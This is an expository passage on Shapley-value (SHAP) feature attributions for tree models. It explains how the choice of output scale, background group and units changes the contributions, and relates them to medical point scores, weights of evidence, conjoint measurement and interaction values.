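The restriction exists because explaining one tree at a time works only on the scale on which the trees add up, which for a boosted classifier is log-odds. Lundberg and colleagues write that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output, so they use an approximation. For each background case, the algorithm computes the log-odds contributions and multiplies them all by the same factor, which makes them add up to the difference in probability. It then averages the results over the background cases.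 These averages add up correctly, but in general they aren't the exact Shapley values of the probability.

### Log-odds contributions are not probability points

Equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Suppose a patient starts at a log-odds of −3 and features keep adding 2:

| Log-odds | Probability | Gain from the last +2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −1 | 26.9% | 22 points |
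| 1 | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4 points |

So a contribution of +2 can raise the predicted risk by 46 percentage points or by only 4, depending on the patient's log-odds from the other features. It always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but this is easy to mistake for multiplying the risk by 7.4. Going from log-odds of −3 to −1 multiplies the risk by 5.7, and going from 1 to 3 multiplies it by only 1.3.

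If two features each add 2 to a patient's log-odds and together raise them from −3 to 1, the first feature added raises the probability by 22 percentage points and the second by 46. Crediting the features with these different amounts would be arbitrary, because either could be added first. A Shapley breakdown of the probability averages over both orders and gives each feature 34 points.

The choice of scale can also change which feature comes out on top. Take a model that adds up its features in log-odds, a case with a log-odds of 3, and two background cases, P and Q. P differs from the case in two features: $i$, which adds 4 to the case's log-odds relative to P, and $k$, which subtracts 8. P's own log-odds are therefore 7. Q differs only in feature $j$, which adds 3, so Q's log-odds are 0. Each contribution is the average over P and Q:

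| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 3.5 | 0.750 |
| Feature $i$ | +2.0 | +0.171 |
| Feature $j$ | +1.5 | +0.226 |
| Feature $k$ | −4.0 | −0.194 |
| Output | 3.0 | 0.953 |

Feature $i$ has a larger contribution than $j$ in log-odds but a smaller one in probability, because P already has a probability of 99.9%. If $i$ changes before $k$, it can add almost nothing. If $k$ changes first, the probability falls to 26.9%, and $i$ then raises it by 68 percentage points. The average of the two is 34 points, which comes to 17 after averaging with Q, where $i$ makes no difference. Feature $j$ raises the probability from 50% to 95.3%, and half of that increase is 23 points.

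These are exact Shapley values on both scales. TreeExplainer's approximation would shrink $i$'s contribution further, to 0.023, and leave $j$'s at 0.226. For each background case, the approximation multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, which can't change their order. The reversal under the approximation therefore comes entirely from averaging over cases with different factors.

Neither ranking is wrong, but a lender explaining a rejection would name $i$ as the main factor on one scale and $j$ on the other. The Shapley conditions don't determine which scale to use.

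The totals also have opposite signs. The contributions add up to −0.5 in log-odds, which puts the case below the base value, but to +0.203 in probability, which puts it above. A base value of 3.5 in log-odds corresponds to a probability of 97.1%, but the average probability of P and Q is only 75%, so converting a log-odds base value into a percentage does not give the average risk.

### Compared with whom?

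A breakdown compares the model's output for a case with the base value, which is the model's average output over the background data or, in the path-dependent mode, over the training cases. Using a different comparison group can change the base value and the contributions, even though the model, the case and the output stay the same.

Lundberg and colleagues' figures for age and sex can serve as a rough example. Suppose that seven years of age add 0.6 to the log hazard, that being male adds another 0.6, and that nothing else matters. If a 50-year-old woman scores 0, a 64-year-old woman scores 1.2. Her breakdown depends on the background group:

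| Background group | Base value | Age | Sex | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with an average age of 50, half of them men | 0.3 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Women with an average age of 50 | 0 | +1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Women aged 64 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Men with an average age of 71 | 2.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

Her age raises her score, lowers it or has no effect, depending on the breakdown. All four breakdowns are correct answers to different questions. A public health researcher may want to know why her risk is above the average for adults. Her doctor, who knows that she is 64, may care more about why her risk differs from that of other women of 64, and then her age should contribute nothing.

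The choice of group also affects one argument for Shapley values, that they agree with human intuition. In Lundberg and colleagues' test, 33 people divided a "sickness score" among a patient's symptoms, and the methods used a healthy population as background. In one of the models, a fever and a cough each add 2 to the score. A patient with a cough and no fever scores 2, and compared with people who have no symptoms, the cough contributes +2 and the missing fever 0. If the background is instead a group in which half the patients have each symptom, the base value is 2, the cough contributes +1 and the missing fever −1. Few people would give a negative share of the score to a fever that the patient doesn't have. The agreement is therefore evidence for the Shapley rule combined with a healthy background, and might not have been found with a different background.

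The average output may also be a value that the model predicts for nobody. The tree in the previous section predicted either 0 or 100, but its base value was 25 when the features were independent. If half the patients on a ward have a risk of 2% and the other half 60%, the base value is 31%, and a breakdown explains how each patient's risk differs from 31%, which is no patient's actual risk. Comparing the patient with a single real person avoids this, but the contributions then also reflect whatever is unusual about that person.

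### Stated, rescaled and missing units in medical studies

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, state their units, but they use two. They trained boosted trees on 47,261 participants in an American health survey and explained them with TreeExplainer. In their methods section, they say that the SHAP values add up to the log-odds. For individual people, though, they explain the predicted probability of dying within five years, such as 0.02 for a person who was still alive after five years and 0.61 for one who had died. They define the base value as the mean risk score. A careful reader can work out what every number means, but the size of a bar in an individual's explanation isn't comparable with a log-odds value elsewhere in the paper. In a supplement, Qiu and colleagues also vary the comparison group by explaining predictions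 using different age distributions.

*Personalized survival probabilities for SARS-CoV-2 positive patients by explainable machine learning* (Zucco, Agius and colleagues, 2022) converts feature contributions from log-odds to percentages. The study covers 33,938 people in eastern Denmark who tested positive for the coronavirus. For each of the 12 weeks after the test, the model predicts the probability that a patient who is still alive will die in that week. Zucco and colleagues averaged the log-odds contributions from five models and converted them into probabilities "by linear scaling". They don't give the scaling factor in their methods section. The relation between log-odds and probability isn't linear, so no single factor can be right for every patient. A separate factor for each patient could make the total right, but would still divide that total among the features in proportion to their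 log-odds contributions.

The paper reports that some patients with more than 20 ordered medicines had up to 40% higher risk of death. The plot's vertical axis is in probability and each dot is a patient-week, so this probably means an increase of up to 40 percentage points in the predicted risk for a single week. Readers could easily mistake it for a 40% relative increase, or for a change in the risk over all 12 weeks.

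The percentages may also be inflated. Only about 5% of the patients died, so Zucco and colleagues gave deaths 100 times the weight of other outcomes in training. This weighting raises the predicted probabilities unless someone corrects them afterwards, and the methods section mentions no correction. A model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would predict a risk of about 50% for a patient whose true weekly risk was 1%. The 40 points are probably a reasonable sign of which patients the model rates as high-risk, but I wouldn't tell a patient that they are a change in the chance of dying.

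*Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not state the unit of its feature contributions. The model uses seven laboratory values to predict whether a child with sepsis in intensive care will die. The paper shows breakdowns for two children, one with a predicted risk of 14.7% who survived and one with a predicted risk of 88.7% who died. Neither the text nor the captions name the output scale, the base value or the background data. The captions describe the bars as raising or lowering a probability, but the software's default for an XGBoost classifier is log-odds. If the base value was near the study's 16.9% death rate, the second child's contributions add up to about +3.7 in log-odds or +72 in percentage points.

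The point of comparison matters for the first child. Chen and colleagues describe this child as low risk, and the predicted risk of 14.7% is slightly below the death rate in the study. But it is above 12.1%, the cutoff they chose for separating high risk from low, so their web tool would presumably put the child in the high-risk group. A breakdown that starts from the average explains why the prediction is a little lower than usual for a child with sepsis, but a doctor who sees a high-risk label would want to know why the prediction is above the cutoff.

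### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist, published in July 2026, for studies that report contributions of this kind. Their argument is that every method depends on choices that readers rarely see, and that a contribution has a meaning only relative to those choices. Four of the items bear directly on units and comparisons:

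- The model and the exact output under explanation, such as a log-odds score, a probability, a regression output or a loss. This fixes what the contributions add up to.
- What counts as a feature, and whether the authors normalised, clipped or otherwise transformed the contributions before displaying them.
- The baseline or the background distribution, including the number of cases drawn from it. This fixes the point of comparison.
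- The treatment of unknown features, for example interventional or conditional, because this defines what it means for a feature to be absent.

The other six items cover the sampling design, the mathematical conditions the method meets, approximation error, checks that the contributions depend on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known ways the method can fail in the given setting. The aim is to let another researcher reproduce the contributions and judge whether they suit the user's question.

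Sarpong and Commey accept that contributions change with the baseline, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. They see a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one set of contributions as the only correct one. By this standard, all four breakdowns of the prediction for the 64-year-old woman are acceptable if each comes with its background group, but the original diagram is not.

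They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and one of their own examples shows how hard it is to fill in. The example applies TreeExplainer to a boosted-tree model of credit risk. The output is the probability of default, the background is 1,000 cases from the training data, and the entry for approximation reads "exact computation; no sampling error". But for a boosted classifier that adds up its trees in log-odds, TreeExplainer only approximates the Shapley values of the probability. If the 1,000 cases are a sample from a larger training set, the base value and the contributions also have sampling error.

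## When does it make sense to add contributions?

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also asked why adding the numbers makes sense in the domain. The question comes from an argument near the start of their survey about linear models, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results. In medicine the features are usually different kinds of quantities, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature, and they point out that the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature is not part of medical language. They doubt that even a weighted sum of systolic pressure (while the heart pumps) and diastolic pressure (between beats) has a clear meaning.

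Huber and colleagues restate the argument with an invented rule for diagnosing cancer. The rule adds 0.3 times a tumour's size in square millimetres, 0.4 times a measure of its shape and 0.5 times its percentage growth since the last test. A total above 10 means cancer. They ask whether anybody would have surgery because of such a total, even if the rule had made no mistakes on the available data. They have the same doubts about SHAP because it is based on linear models.

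A feature's apparent importance can also depend on its units. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to its output for every decimetre of an object's length and 2 for every kilogram of its mass. Mass looks four times as important as length. If length is recorded in metres instead, its coefficient becomes 5, and length looks more important than mass, although the model makes the same predictions. Kovalerchuk's survey illustrates this by plotting the same dividing line between two classes in both units. The line is flat in decimetres and steep in metres.

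### Coefficients and contributions

Multiplying the coefficient by a length removes the difficulty with units. An object measured as 20 decimetres long has a contribution of 20 × 0.5 = 10, and the same object measured as 2 metres long has a contribution of 2 × 5 = 10. The coefficient is an amount of output per unit of length, so the units of length cancel and the product is in the unit of the output.

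SHAP values work the same way, except that they start from the average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the formula for a linear model with independent features. While a feature is unknown, its average $\mu_i$ stands in for it. When its value $x_i$ becomes known, the term $\beta_i\mu_i$ in the model's sum changes to $\beta_i x_i$, and this change is the same whichever other features are already known. Every order of joining therefore gives the same answer, the formula from the loan experiment:

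$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

If an object is 20 decimetres long, the average length is 16 decimetres and the coefficient is 0.5 per decimetre, the object's length contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. In metres, the coefficient is 5 and the contribution is still 5 × 0.4 = 2. Subtracting the average also keeps the contribution the same when the units have different zeros. With a coefficient of 3 per degree Celsius and an average of 37 °C, a temperature of 39 °C contributes 3 × 2 = 6. In Fahrenheit, the coefficient is 1.67, the difference from the average is 3.6 degrees, and the contribution is again 6. Without the subtraction, the products would be 117 in Celsius and 170 in Fahrenheit.

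A tree has no coefficients, so changing a feature's units changes only the thresholds in its tests. Switching from decimetres to metres turns the test "longer than 15" into "longer than 1.5". Every case still reaches the same leaf, so TreeExplainer returns the same contributions.

The objection about units is therefore right about coefficients. Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 don't show that a tumour's size matters less than its growth, since the 0.3 becomes 30 when size is measured in square centimetres. But the objection doesn't apply to adding contributions. The contributions of blood pressure and temperature, for example, are both amounts of the model's output, so they share a unit and can be added. Kumar and colleagues reject Shapley values as a general measure of feature importance, but accept that these values agree with common intuition for linear models.

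Doctors use a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure called mean arterial pressure. It is the average pressure over a heartbeat, and is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. A sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.1 would have no such name or use. Whether a sum has a meaning therefore depends on what the total measures. The quantities added don't need to be similar, and similarity alone doesn't give their sum a meaning.

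Huber and colleagues write that three apples and four oranges are neither seven apples nor seven oranges, but they are seven fruits. They think it is much harder to find a common item like "fruit" for blood pressure and temperature without losing the medical meaning. In an additive breakdown, the only candidate is the model's output, so the question is whether the sum measures a quantity that exists in the domain, and whether it makes sense there to speak of parts of that quantity.

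### Minutes and money

The simplest reason to add two amounts is that they can be physically combined. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, give the example of two lumps of clay, whose weight when joined is the sum of their separate weights. Measurement theorists call this joining *concatenation*. Temperatures don't add this way, since pouring water at 20 °C into water at 40 °C doesn't make water at 60 °C.

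Adding contributions makes sense when the model predicts a duration or a sum of money. The hospital model in the TreeExplainer work predicts how many minutes a procedure will take. If the type of procedure contributes +25 minutes and the surgeon −10, a scheduler understands both numbers and knows what a net 15 minutes means for the next patient. The scheduler can add the two contributions because both are in minutes, even though a surgeon and a type of procedure are different kinds of things.

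Besides sharing a unit, the minutes have to follow one another. Suppose two preparations take 20 and 30 minutes, and the staff do them at the same time. Together they take 30 minutes, and a Shapley breakdown gives 10 minutes to the shorter one and 20 to the longer. These numbers add up to the total, but a manager who dropped the shorter preparation to save 10 minutes would save no time, because the longer one would still take 30.

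There is no way to combine risks of death that is like joining lumps of clay, so adding contributions to a risk score needs some other justification. People in medicine already use at least two.

### Weights of evidence

One is to treat each feature as a piece of evidence. The *weight of evidence* of a finding $E$ for a hypothesis $H$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

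$$W(H:E) = \log\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, thought it almost as important as probability. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) proposes it as a basis for explaining classifiers. In the paper's example, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with the flu as in a patient without the flu, so by Bayes' rule a fever doubles the odds of flu. With logarithms to base 2, this doubling counts as 1 bit.

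If the findings are independent given the outcome, their weights simply add:

$$\text{log-odds after the findings} = \text{log-odds before} + W(H:E_1) + \dots + W(H:E_n).$$

Independence given the outcome means that, among people with the flu, having one symptom doesn't change the chance of having another, and the same is true among people without the flu. Suppose 20% of a doctor's patients have the flu, which is odds of 1 to 4, or −2 bits. If fever and chills each add 1 bit, the total for a patient with both is 0 bits, which is a 50% chance of flu.

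Suppose chills occur in exactly the patients who have a fever. A doctor who has seen the fever then learns nothing from the chills. The correct total is −1 bit, a chance of 33%, but the simple sum counts the same evidence twice. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues handle dependence with the chain rule of probability, which replaces the second weight with the weight of the chills *given* the fever. This makes the total correct, but whichever finding comes first gets the whole bit and the other gets none. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley's rule does, would give each finding half a bit. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also allow a group of related symptoms to have a single weight, which avoids dividing the credit among them.

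Good proved that the weight of evidence is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of conditions. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) explains that one of these conditions is additivity, in the form that takes dependence into account. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values also assumes that the answer is a sum. But the weight of evidence has an advantage for readers in medicine, because each term compares how often a finding occurs among people with and without a disease, and doctors already use such likelihood ratios to interpret tests.

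A SHAP value is not quite the same thing, even in the most favourable case. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, study naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent given the outcome. If $W_i$ is the weight of evidence that feature $i$ provides in one case, and $\overline{W}_i$ is the average of this weight over the reference population, the SHAP value in log-odds is

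$$\phi_i = a_i\,(W_i - \overline{W}_i).$$

The factor $a_i$ lets the classifier give some features less influence than others. If $a_i = 1$, the SHAP value is the weight of evidence minus its average.

Subtracting the average can reverse the sign of a contribution. In a clinic during an epidemic, where most patients have the flu and a high fever, the average evidence from body temperature might be +1.5 bits. A patient's mild fever might be worth +1 bit, which doubles the odds of flu, but its SHAP value would be −0.5. A doctor would be wrong to read the minus sign as evidence against flu. The average cancels when she compares two patients, and Lemaire and Clérot use this to prove that differences between patients' SHAP values equal the differences between their weights of evidence, multiplied by the same factors.

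Boosted trees are further from this ideal. They estimate the log-odds from all the features at once, without estimating how common each finding is among the sick and the healthy. Their contributions therefore aren't necessarily weights of evidence, even though they have the right unit. Calibration matters too. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that a classifier computes its likelihoods from a statistical model that may not match the true distribution of the data. If a classifier assigns 1 bit to a finding that is equally common among the sick and the healthy, that contribution makes the sum 1 bit too high.

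### Clinical point scores

Huber and colleagues ask how many doctors would be willing to make life-critical decisions based on weighted sums of unlike features. Many already consult such sums, in the form of point scores. *Development and Internal Validation of a Bailout Risk Score in PCI*, published in January 2026, presents one for patients about to have narrowed heart arteries widened with a drug-coated balloon. It estimates the risk that they will need a stent after all. A previous bypass operation counts +3, diffuse disease in the artery +2, and treatment with lipid-lowering drugs −2. Points for such different features can be added because each point stands for a fixed amount of risk on the log-odds scale.

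The usual method comes from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* describes the steps. The researchers fit a regression model, divide each risk factor into categories, and choose a reference value for each category, such as the midpoint of an age group. They pick a base category that gets 0 points. For every other category, they multiply the regression coefficient by the distance from the base category, divide by a constant $B$, and round to a whole number. The product, before division and rounding, is the feature's contribution in a linear model, measured from a reference patient instead of the average one.

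The constant $B$ sets how much one point is worth. *Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction* presents a Swedish score for people who have had a heart attack, in which one point equals five years of ageing. Each year of age adds 0.078 to the log hazard, so $B$ is 5 × 0.078 = 0.39. A 78-year-old is in an age group with a midpoint of 77, which is 20 years above the youngest group's midpoint of 57, and so gets 4 points. Diabetes adds 0.515 to the log hazard, or 1.3 points, which rounds to 1. A patient who doesn't know what a hazard is can still understand that having diabetes is about as bad for the outlook as being five years older.

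The same translation works for SHAP values. In the mortality model from the TreeExplainer work, seven years of age correspond to about 0.6 in log hazard. At that rate, a blood pressure of 180 contributes as much as two to seven extra years of age. The conversion is rough because it assumes that a year adds the same amount at any age, but it gives doctors and patients a comparison they can judge in place of a number with no medical meaning.

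A point score also comes with a table that converts the total into a risk. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days* presents a score for patients about to have vascular surgery. It assigns 1 point for diabetes, 1 point for surgery on the arteries of the lower abdomen and pelvis, and 3 points for a high level of a hormone that signals strain on the heart.

| Total points | Estimated risk of a major cardiac event |
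|---|---|
| 0 | 2.49% |
| 1 | 5.01% |
| 2 | 9.83% |
| 3 | 18.40% |
| 4 | 31.80% |
| 5 | 49.10% |

The first point adds 2.5 percentage points of risk and the last adds 17.3, but every point multiplies the odds by about 2.07. The factor is constant because of the regression formula that produced the table, not because patients were found to follow this pattern. For the table to be accurate, diabetes has to multiply the odds by the same factor whether or not the hormone level is high. If it doesn't, the effect of a point on the odds differs between people, and the table gives the wrong risk for some combinations with the same total.

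Overlapping features are a problem here too. In the Framingham chart for men reproduced by the American Academy of Family Physicians, a systolic pressure of 160 or more is worth 3 points and a diastolic pressure between 90 and 99 is worth 2. A man with a reading of 165 over 92 gets 3 points, not 5, because only the higher of the two scores counts. The chart's designers evidently saw a problem with adding the two pressures, which Kovalerchuk's survey also identifies. They still added the points for the other features.

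Rounding can also make a point score less accurate. Health Imaging reported on a study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* which found that the simplified Framingham points may underestimate the risk of millions of Americans, compared with the original formula. SHAP values avoid this problem because nobody needs to round them for mental arithmetic. Unlike a point score, though, a SHAP breakdown for a single patient usually doesn't come with a stated value for one unit or a table of what the totals mean.

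### Additive conjoint measurement

Evidence and point scores both assume that effects add up on some scale. In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory, called *additive conjoint measurement*, that makes it possible to test this assumption without choosing the scale beforehand. It starts with only an ordering of cases, such as a doctor's ranking of patients from lowest to highest risk. If the ordering has certain patterns, one can assign numbers to the levels of each feature so that the sums put the cases in the same order. As Perline and colleagues explain, this tests whether a rescaling that preserves the order can remove the interaction between the features.

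Suppose a doctor ranks nine kinds of patient, with 1 for the lowest risk and 9 for the highest:

| | Normal blood pressure | Raised | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Age 60 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Age 70 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranking looks reasonable. Risk rises with age in every column and with blood pressure in every row, which is one requirement for additivity. But no sum can reproduce it:

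- A 60-year-old with normal pressure ranks above a 50-year-old with raised pressure (3 against 2). Going from 50 to 60 must therefore add more than going from normal to raised.
- A 70-year-old with raised pressure ranks above a 60-year-old with high pressure (8 against 7). Going from 60 to 70 must add more than going from raised to high.
- Taken together, going from 50 to 70 must add more than going from normal to high. A 70-year-old with normal pressure should then rank above a 50-year-old with high pressure, but the ranks are 4 and 6.

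This requirement is called *double cancellation*, because the 60-year-old and the raised pressure cancel out when one adds the two inequalities. If the doctor swaps just the 4 and the 6, a sum becomes possible. Ages 50, 60 and 70 can get 0, 4 and 8 points, and normal, raised and high pressure can get 0, 2 and 5:

| | Normal (0) | Raised (2) | High (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50 (0) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
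| Age 60 (4) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Age 70 (8) | 8 | 10 | 13 |

These totals match the new ranking exactly. Slightly different points would too, but with ever finer steps of age and pressure, the ordering would determine the points up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The effects of unlike quantities can therefore add on a single scale, without age or pressure being a kind of risk and without anyone joining two risks together. But double cancellation alone doesn't guarantee such a scale. Perline and colleagues note that some larger tables pass this test and still aren't additive.

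A Shapley breakdown adds up for every table, including the first, so no such test applies to TreeExplainer's sums. With the ranks as outputs and all nine kinds of patient as background, the base value is 5. The 70-year-old with normal pressure gets 5 + 1.7 − 2.7 = 4, and the 70-year-old with raised pressure gets 5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 8. Being 70 contributes 1.7 for one patient and 2.5 for the other, so although each sum is correct, being 70 doesn't add a fixed amount of risk. On the points scale of the second table, being 70 contributes +4 whatever the blood pressure.

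Real data contain noise, so a few reversed ranks don't prove much. Perline and colleagues therefore recommended the Rasch model from educational testing, a statistical version of the same idea. It assumes that the log-odds of a person getting a test item right equal the person's ability plus the item's easiness. If this holds, the number of right answers contains all the information the answers give about the person's ability, so adding up unlike items loses none of it.

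They tried the model on data from 490 people, using nine yes-or-no facts that the United States Board of Parole combined into a score, such as whether a prisoner had finished school, had used opiates or planned to live with family. They also ran a program that searched for the best additive scale among all rescalings that preserve order. Its estimates for groups of people with the same score had a correlation of 0.997 with those from the Rasch model, so log-odds were very close to the best additive scale for these data. But six of the nine items differed in easiness between people with low and high scores, which the Rasch model doesn't allow, so the total was a decent but incomplete summary of the nine facts.

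### Multiplying instead of adding

People in some fields express effects as ratios. An insurer might charge an older driver in the country 400 dollars, and multiply this by 1.5 for a young driver and by 1.2 for a driver in a city. A young driver in a city then pays 720 dollars. With the older country driver as the comparison, an additive breakdown in dollars is 720 = 400 + 220 + 100. The 220 dollars for youth is the average of the 200-dollar surcharge in the country and the 240-dollar surcharge in the city, and no driver pays 220 dollars for being young. The product 720 = 400 × 1.5 × 1.2 uses the insurer's own numbers.

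Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, propose a method that produces breakdowns of this kind for any model with positive outputs. They argue that many phenomena in insurance, epidemiology, economics and medicine are multiplicative by nature, whereas explanation methods give additive contributions. Their breakdown has the form

$$f(x) = \psi_0 \times \psi_1 \times \psi_2 \times \dots \times \psi_M,$$

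where a factor above 1 raises the output, a factor below 1 lowers it, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged. To get the factors, one computes Shapley values for the logarithm of the output and then takes exponentials. It is therefore the same move as reading a contribution to the log hazard as a multiple of the death rate. In regression models of the type that actuaries traditionally use, with independent features, the factor is $\exp(\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i))$, which is the linear formula in an exponent.

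Bouneder and colleagues tested the method on house prices, diabetes progression and car insurance claims. The product of the factors matched the models' predictions almost exactly, and the estimates stabilized once the method had sampled more than 500 combinations of features. These checks show that the arithmetic works, but not that the phenomena are multiplicative, since the factors would multiply to the prediction for any model with positive outputs.

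The starting value is a geometric mean, which is never above the ordinary average. For premiums of 100 and 900 dollars, the geometric mean is 300 and the average is 500, so an insurer that mistook the starting value for the average premium would underestimate its income. The method also can't handle an output of zero. For probabilities, a factor of 2 may be correct in the breakdown of a 40% risk, but applying it to a patient whose risk is already 60% would give an impossible 120%.

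Multiplying contributions stops being natural once part of the output is a sum. If the insurer also charges every city driver a parking levy of 50 dollars, an older city driver's premium rises from 480 to 530 dollars, a factor of 1.10, and a young city driver's rises from 720 to 770, a factor of 1.07. The levy is the same for both drivers in dollars, while the surcharge for youth is the same as a ratio, so neither an additive nor a multiplicative breakdown can give fixed numbers for both the levy and the surcharge.

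## What does the sum hide when features act together?

The small tree from earlier predicts 100 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Compare it with a model that uses the formula −50 + 75A + 75B. If A and B behave like independent fair coins, both models have an average output of 25, and both predict 100 when A = B = 1. In the formula, each feature contributes 75 × (1 − 0.5) = 37.5 to that prediction, the same as in the tree. Both breakdowns are therefore 100 = 25 + 37.5 + 37.5, but the two models disagree in every other case:

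| Case | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 25 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 25 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | −50 |

In the formula, changing A from 1 to 0 always lowers the output by 75. In the tree, it lowers the output by 100 if B is 1 and makes no difference if B is 0. When one feature's effect depends on another's value, the two features interact. A reader who has only the breakdown can't tell whether A and B interact, so they can't work out how changing A would affect the output.

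Breakdowns of several cases can reveal the difference. In the tree, B = 1 contributes 37.5 when A is 1 but only 12.5 when A is 0, while in the formula it contributes 37.5 both times. Lundberg and colleagues plot a feature's value against its contribution, with one dot per person. If people with the same value have different contributions, an interaction is usually the reason. In the mortality model, the contribution of a blood pressure of 180 varies mainly with age, because high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in younger people. A doctor with only one patient's breakdown has a single dot and can't see this variation.

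### The product example and the additivity axiom

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the contributions carry almost no information. A model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. While any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, because that feature's average is a factor in the product. The last feature to become known is therefore credited with the whole output, and since each feature is last in an equal share of the orderings, each gets $1/d$ of the output, whatever its value. If three features have the values 0.1, 2 and 50, the output is 10 and each contributes 3.33.

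Equal shares are partly justified here, because doubling any of the three values doubles the output, and resetting any of them to its average reduces the output to zero. But raising the 0.1 by one unit adds 100 to the output, while raising the 50 by one unit adds 0.2. Kumar and colleagues have in mind a reader who wants to know which change in the data would move the prediction most, and three equal contributions don't show that.

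Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the *additivity axiom*, which Shapley's original theorem uses where the TreeExplainer paper uses consistency. Under this axiom, a feature's contribution to the sum of two models (two games, in Shapley's theorem) must equal the sum of its contributions to each. This is different from the requirement that the contributions of all features add up to the output. TreeExplainer relies on the axiom when it explains an ensemble one tree at a time. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

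Without the additivity axiom, other rules become possible. One gives nothing to features that never matter and divides the total equally among the others. Take the model 80A + 20B, where A and B are fair coin flips coded 0 or 1, and both come up 1. The Shapley values are 40 and 10, but equal division gives 25 and 25, which hides that A has four times the effect of B. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for contributions to be meaningful in an additive model. They object that Shapley values are as uninformative about a product as equal division is about a sum.

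Rejecting the axiom is not enough to reject the Shapley rule, because Young's version of the uniqueness theorem derives the same rule from consistency instead. Equal division also violates consistency. If the coefficient of B rises from 20 to 40, equal division raises A's contribution from 25 to 30, although A's effect on the prediction has not changed.

A better defence is that any method with one number per feature needs some rule for sharing joint effects. In the tree, A and B each add 25 on their own, which brings the total to 75, but the output is 100. The last 25 appears only when A and B are both known. A method can give it to A or to B, divide it between them, or leave it out and fail to reach 100. Since A and B play the same role, dividing it equally is the obvious choice. In the product example, the same rule applies to a model whose entire output is a joint effect.

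People seem to split joint effects equally when they have to divide them between features. One of the sickness scores in Lundberg and colleagues' user study added 2 for a fever, 2 for a cough, and another 6 if the patient had both. The Shapley rule gives each symptom 5, and the participants' consensus was the same. However, the task asked for one number per symptom, so participants could not assign the 6 to the combination.

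### Giving the joint effect its own number

Lundberg and colleagues saw the limitation themselves. They write that a single number per feature is simple at the cost of combining main effects with interaction effects, and their paper introduces *SHAP interaction values* to separate the two. For a pair of features $i$ and $j$, the starting point is how much more $i$ adds when $j$ is already known:

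$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = (v_{Sij} - v_{Sj}) - (v_{Si} - v_S).$$

Here $S$ is a set of other known features, and $v_S$ is short for the expected output $f_x(S)$. An added $i$ or $j$ means that this feature is known too. The interaction value is a weighted average of $\nabla_{ij}(S)$ over all sets $S$, divided by two because each feature gets half:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S).$$

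The main effect of $i$ is its SHAP value minus its interaction values, $\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \Phi_{ij}$. With two features, $S$ can only be empty. For the tree, $\nabla_{AB}$ is 100 − 50 − 50 + 25 = 25. For the formula, the expected output is 62.5 when only A or only B is known, so $\nabla_{AB}$ is 100 − 62.5 − 62.5 + 25 = 0.

| | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 25 | 25 |
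| Main effect of A | 25 | 37.5 |
| Main effect of B | 25 | 37.5 |
| Joint effect of A and B | 25 | 0 |
| Output | 100 | 100 |

One case is now enough to tell the two models apart.

In the kidney disease data, which had 333 features from 10,745 patient visits, this method revealed an interaction between white blood cell count and blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A high white cell count raises the model's predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen is also high. Since white cells are a common marker of inflammation, Lundberg and colleagues read this as support for the hypothesis that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function in such patients. The interaction is a pattern the model learned, so it can suggest that hypothesis but not establish it.

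In the mortality data, being male raises the predicted risk at every age, but ordinary contributions don't show clearly how the gap between men and women changes with age. The interaction values for age and sex show that the gap is widest at about 60. The authors suggest heart disease in men around that age as a plausible reason.

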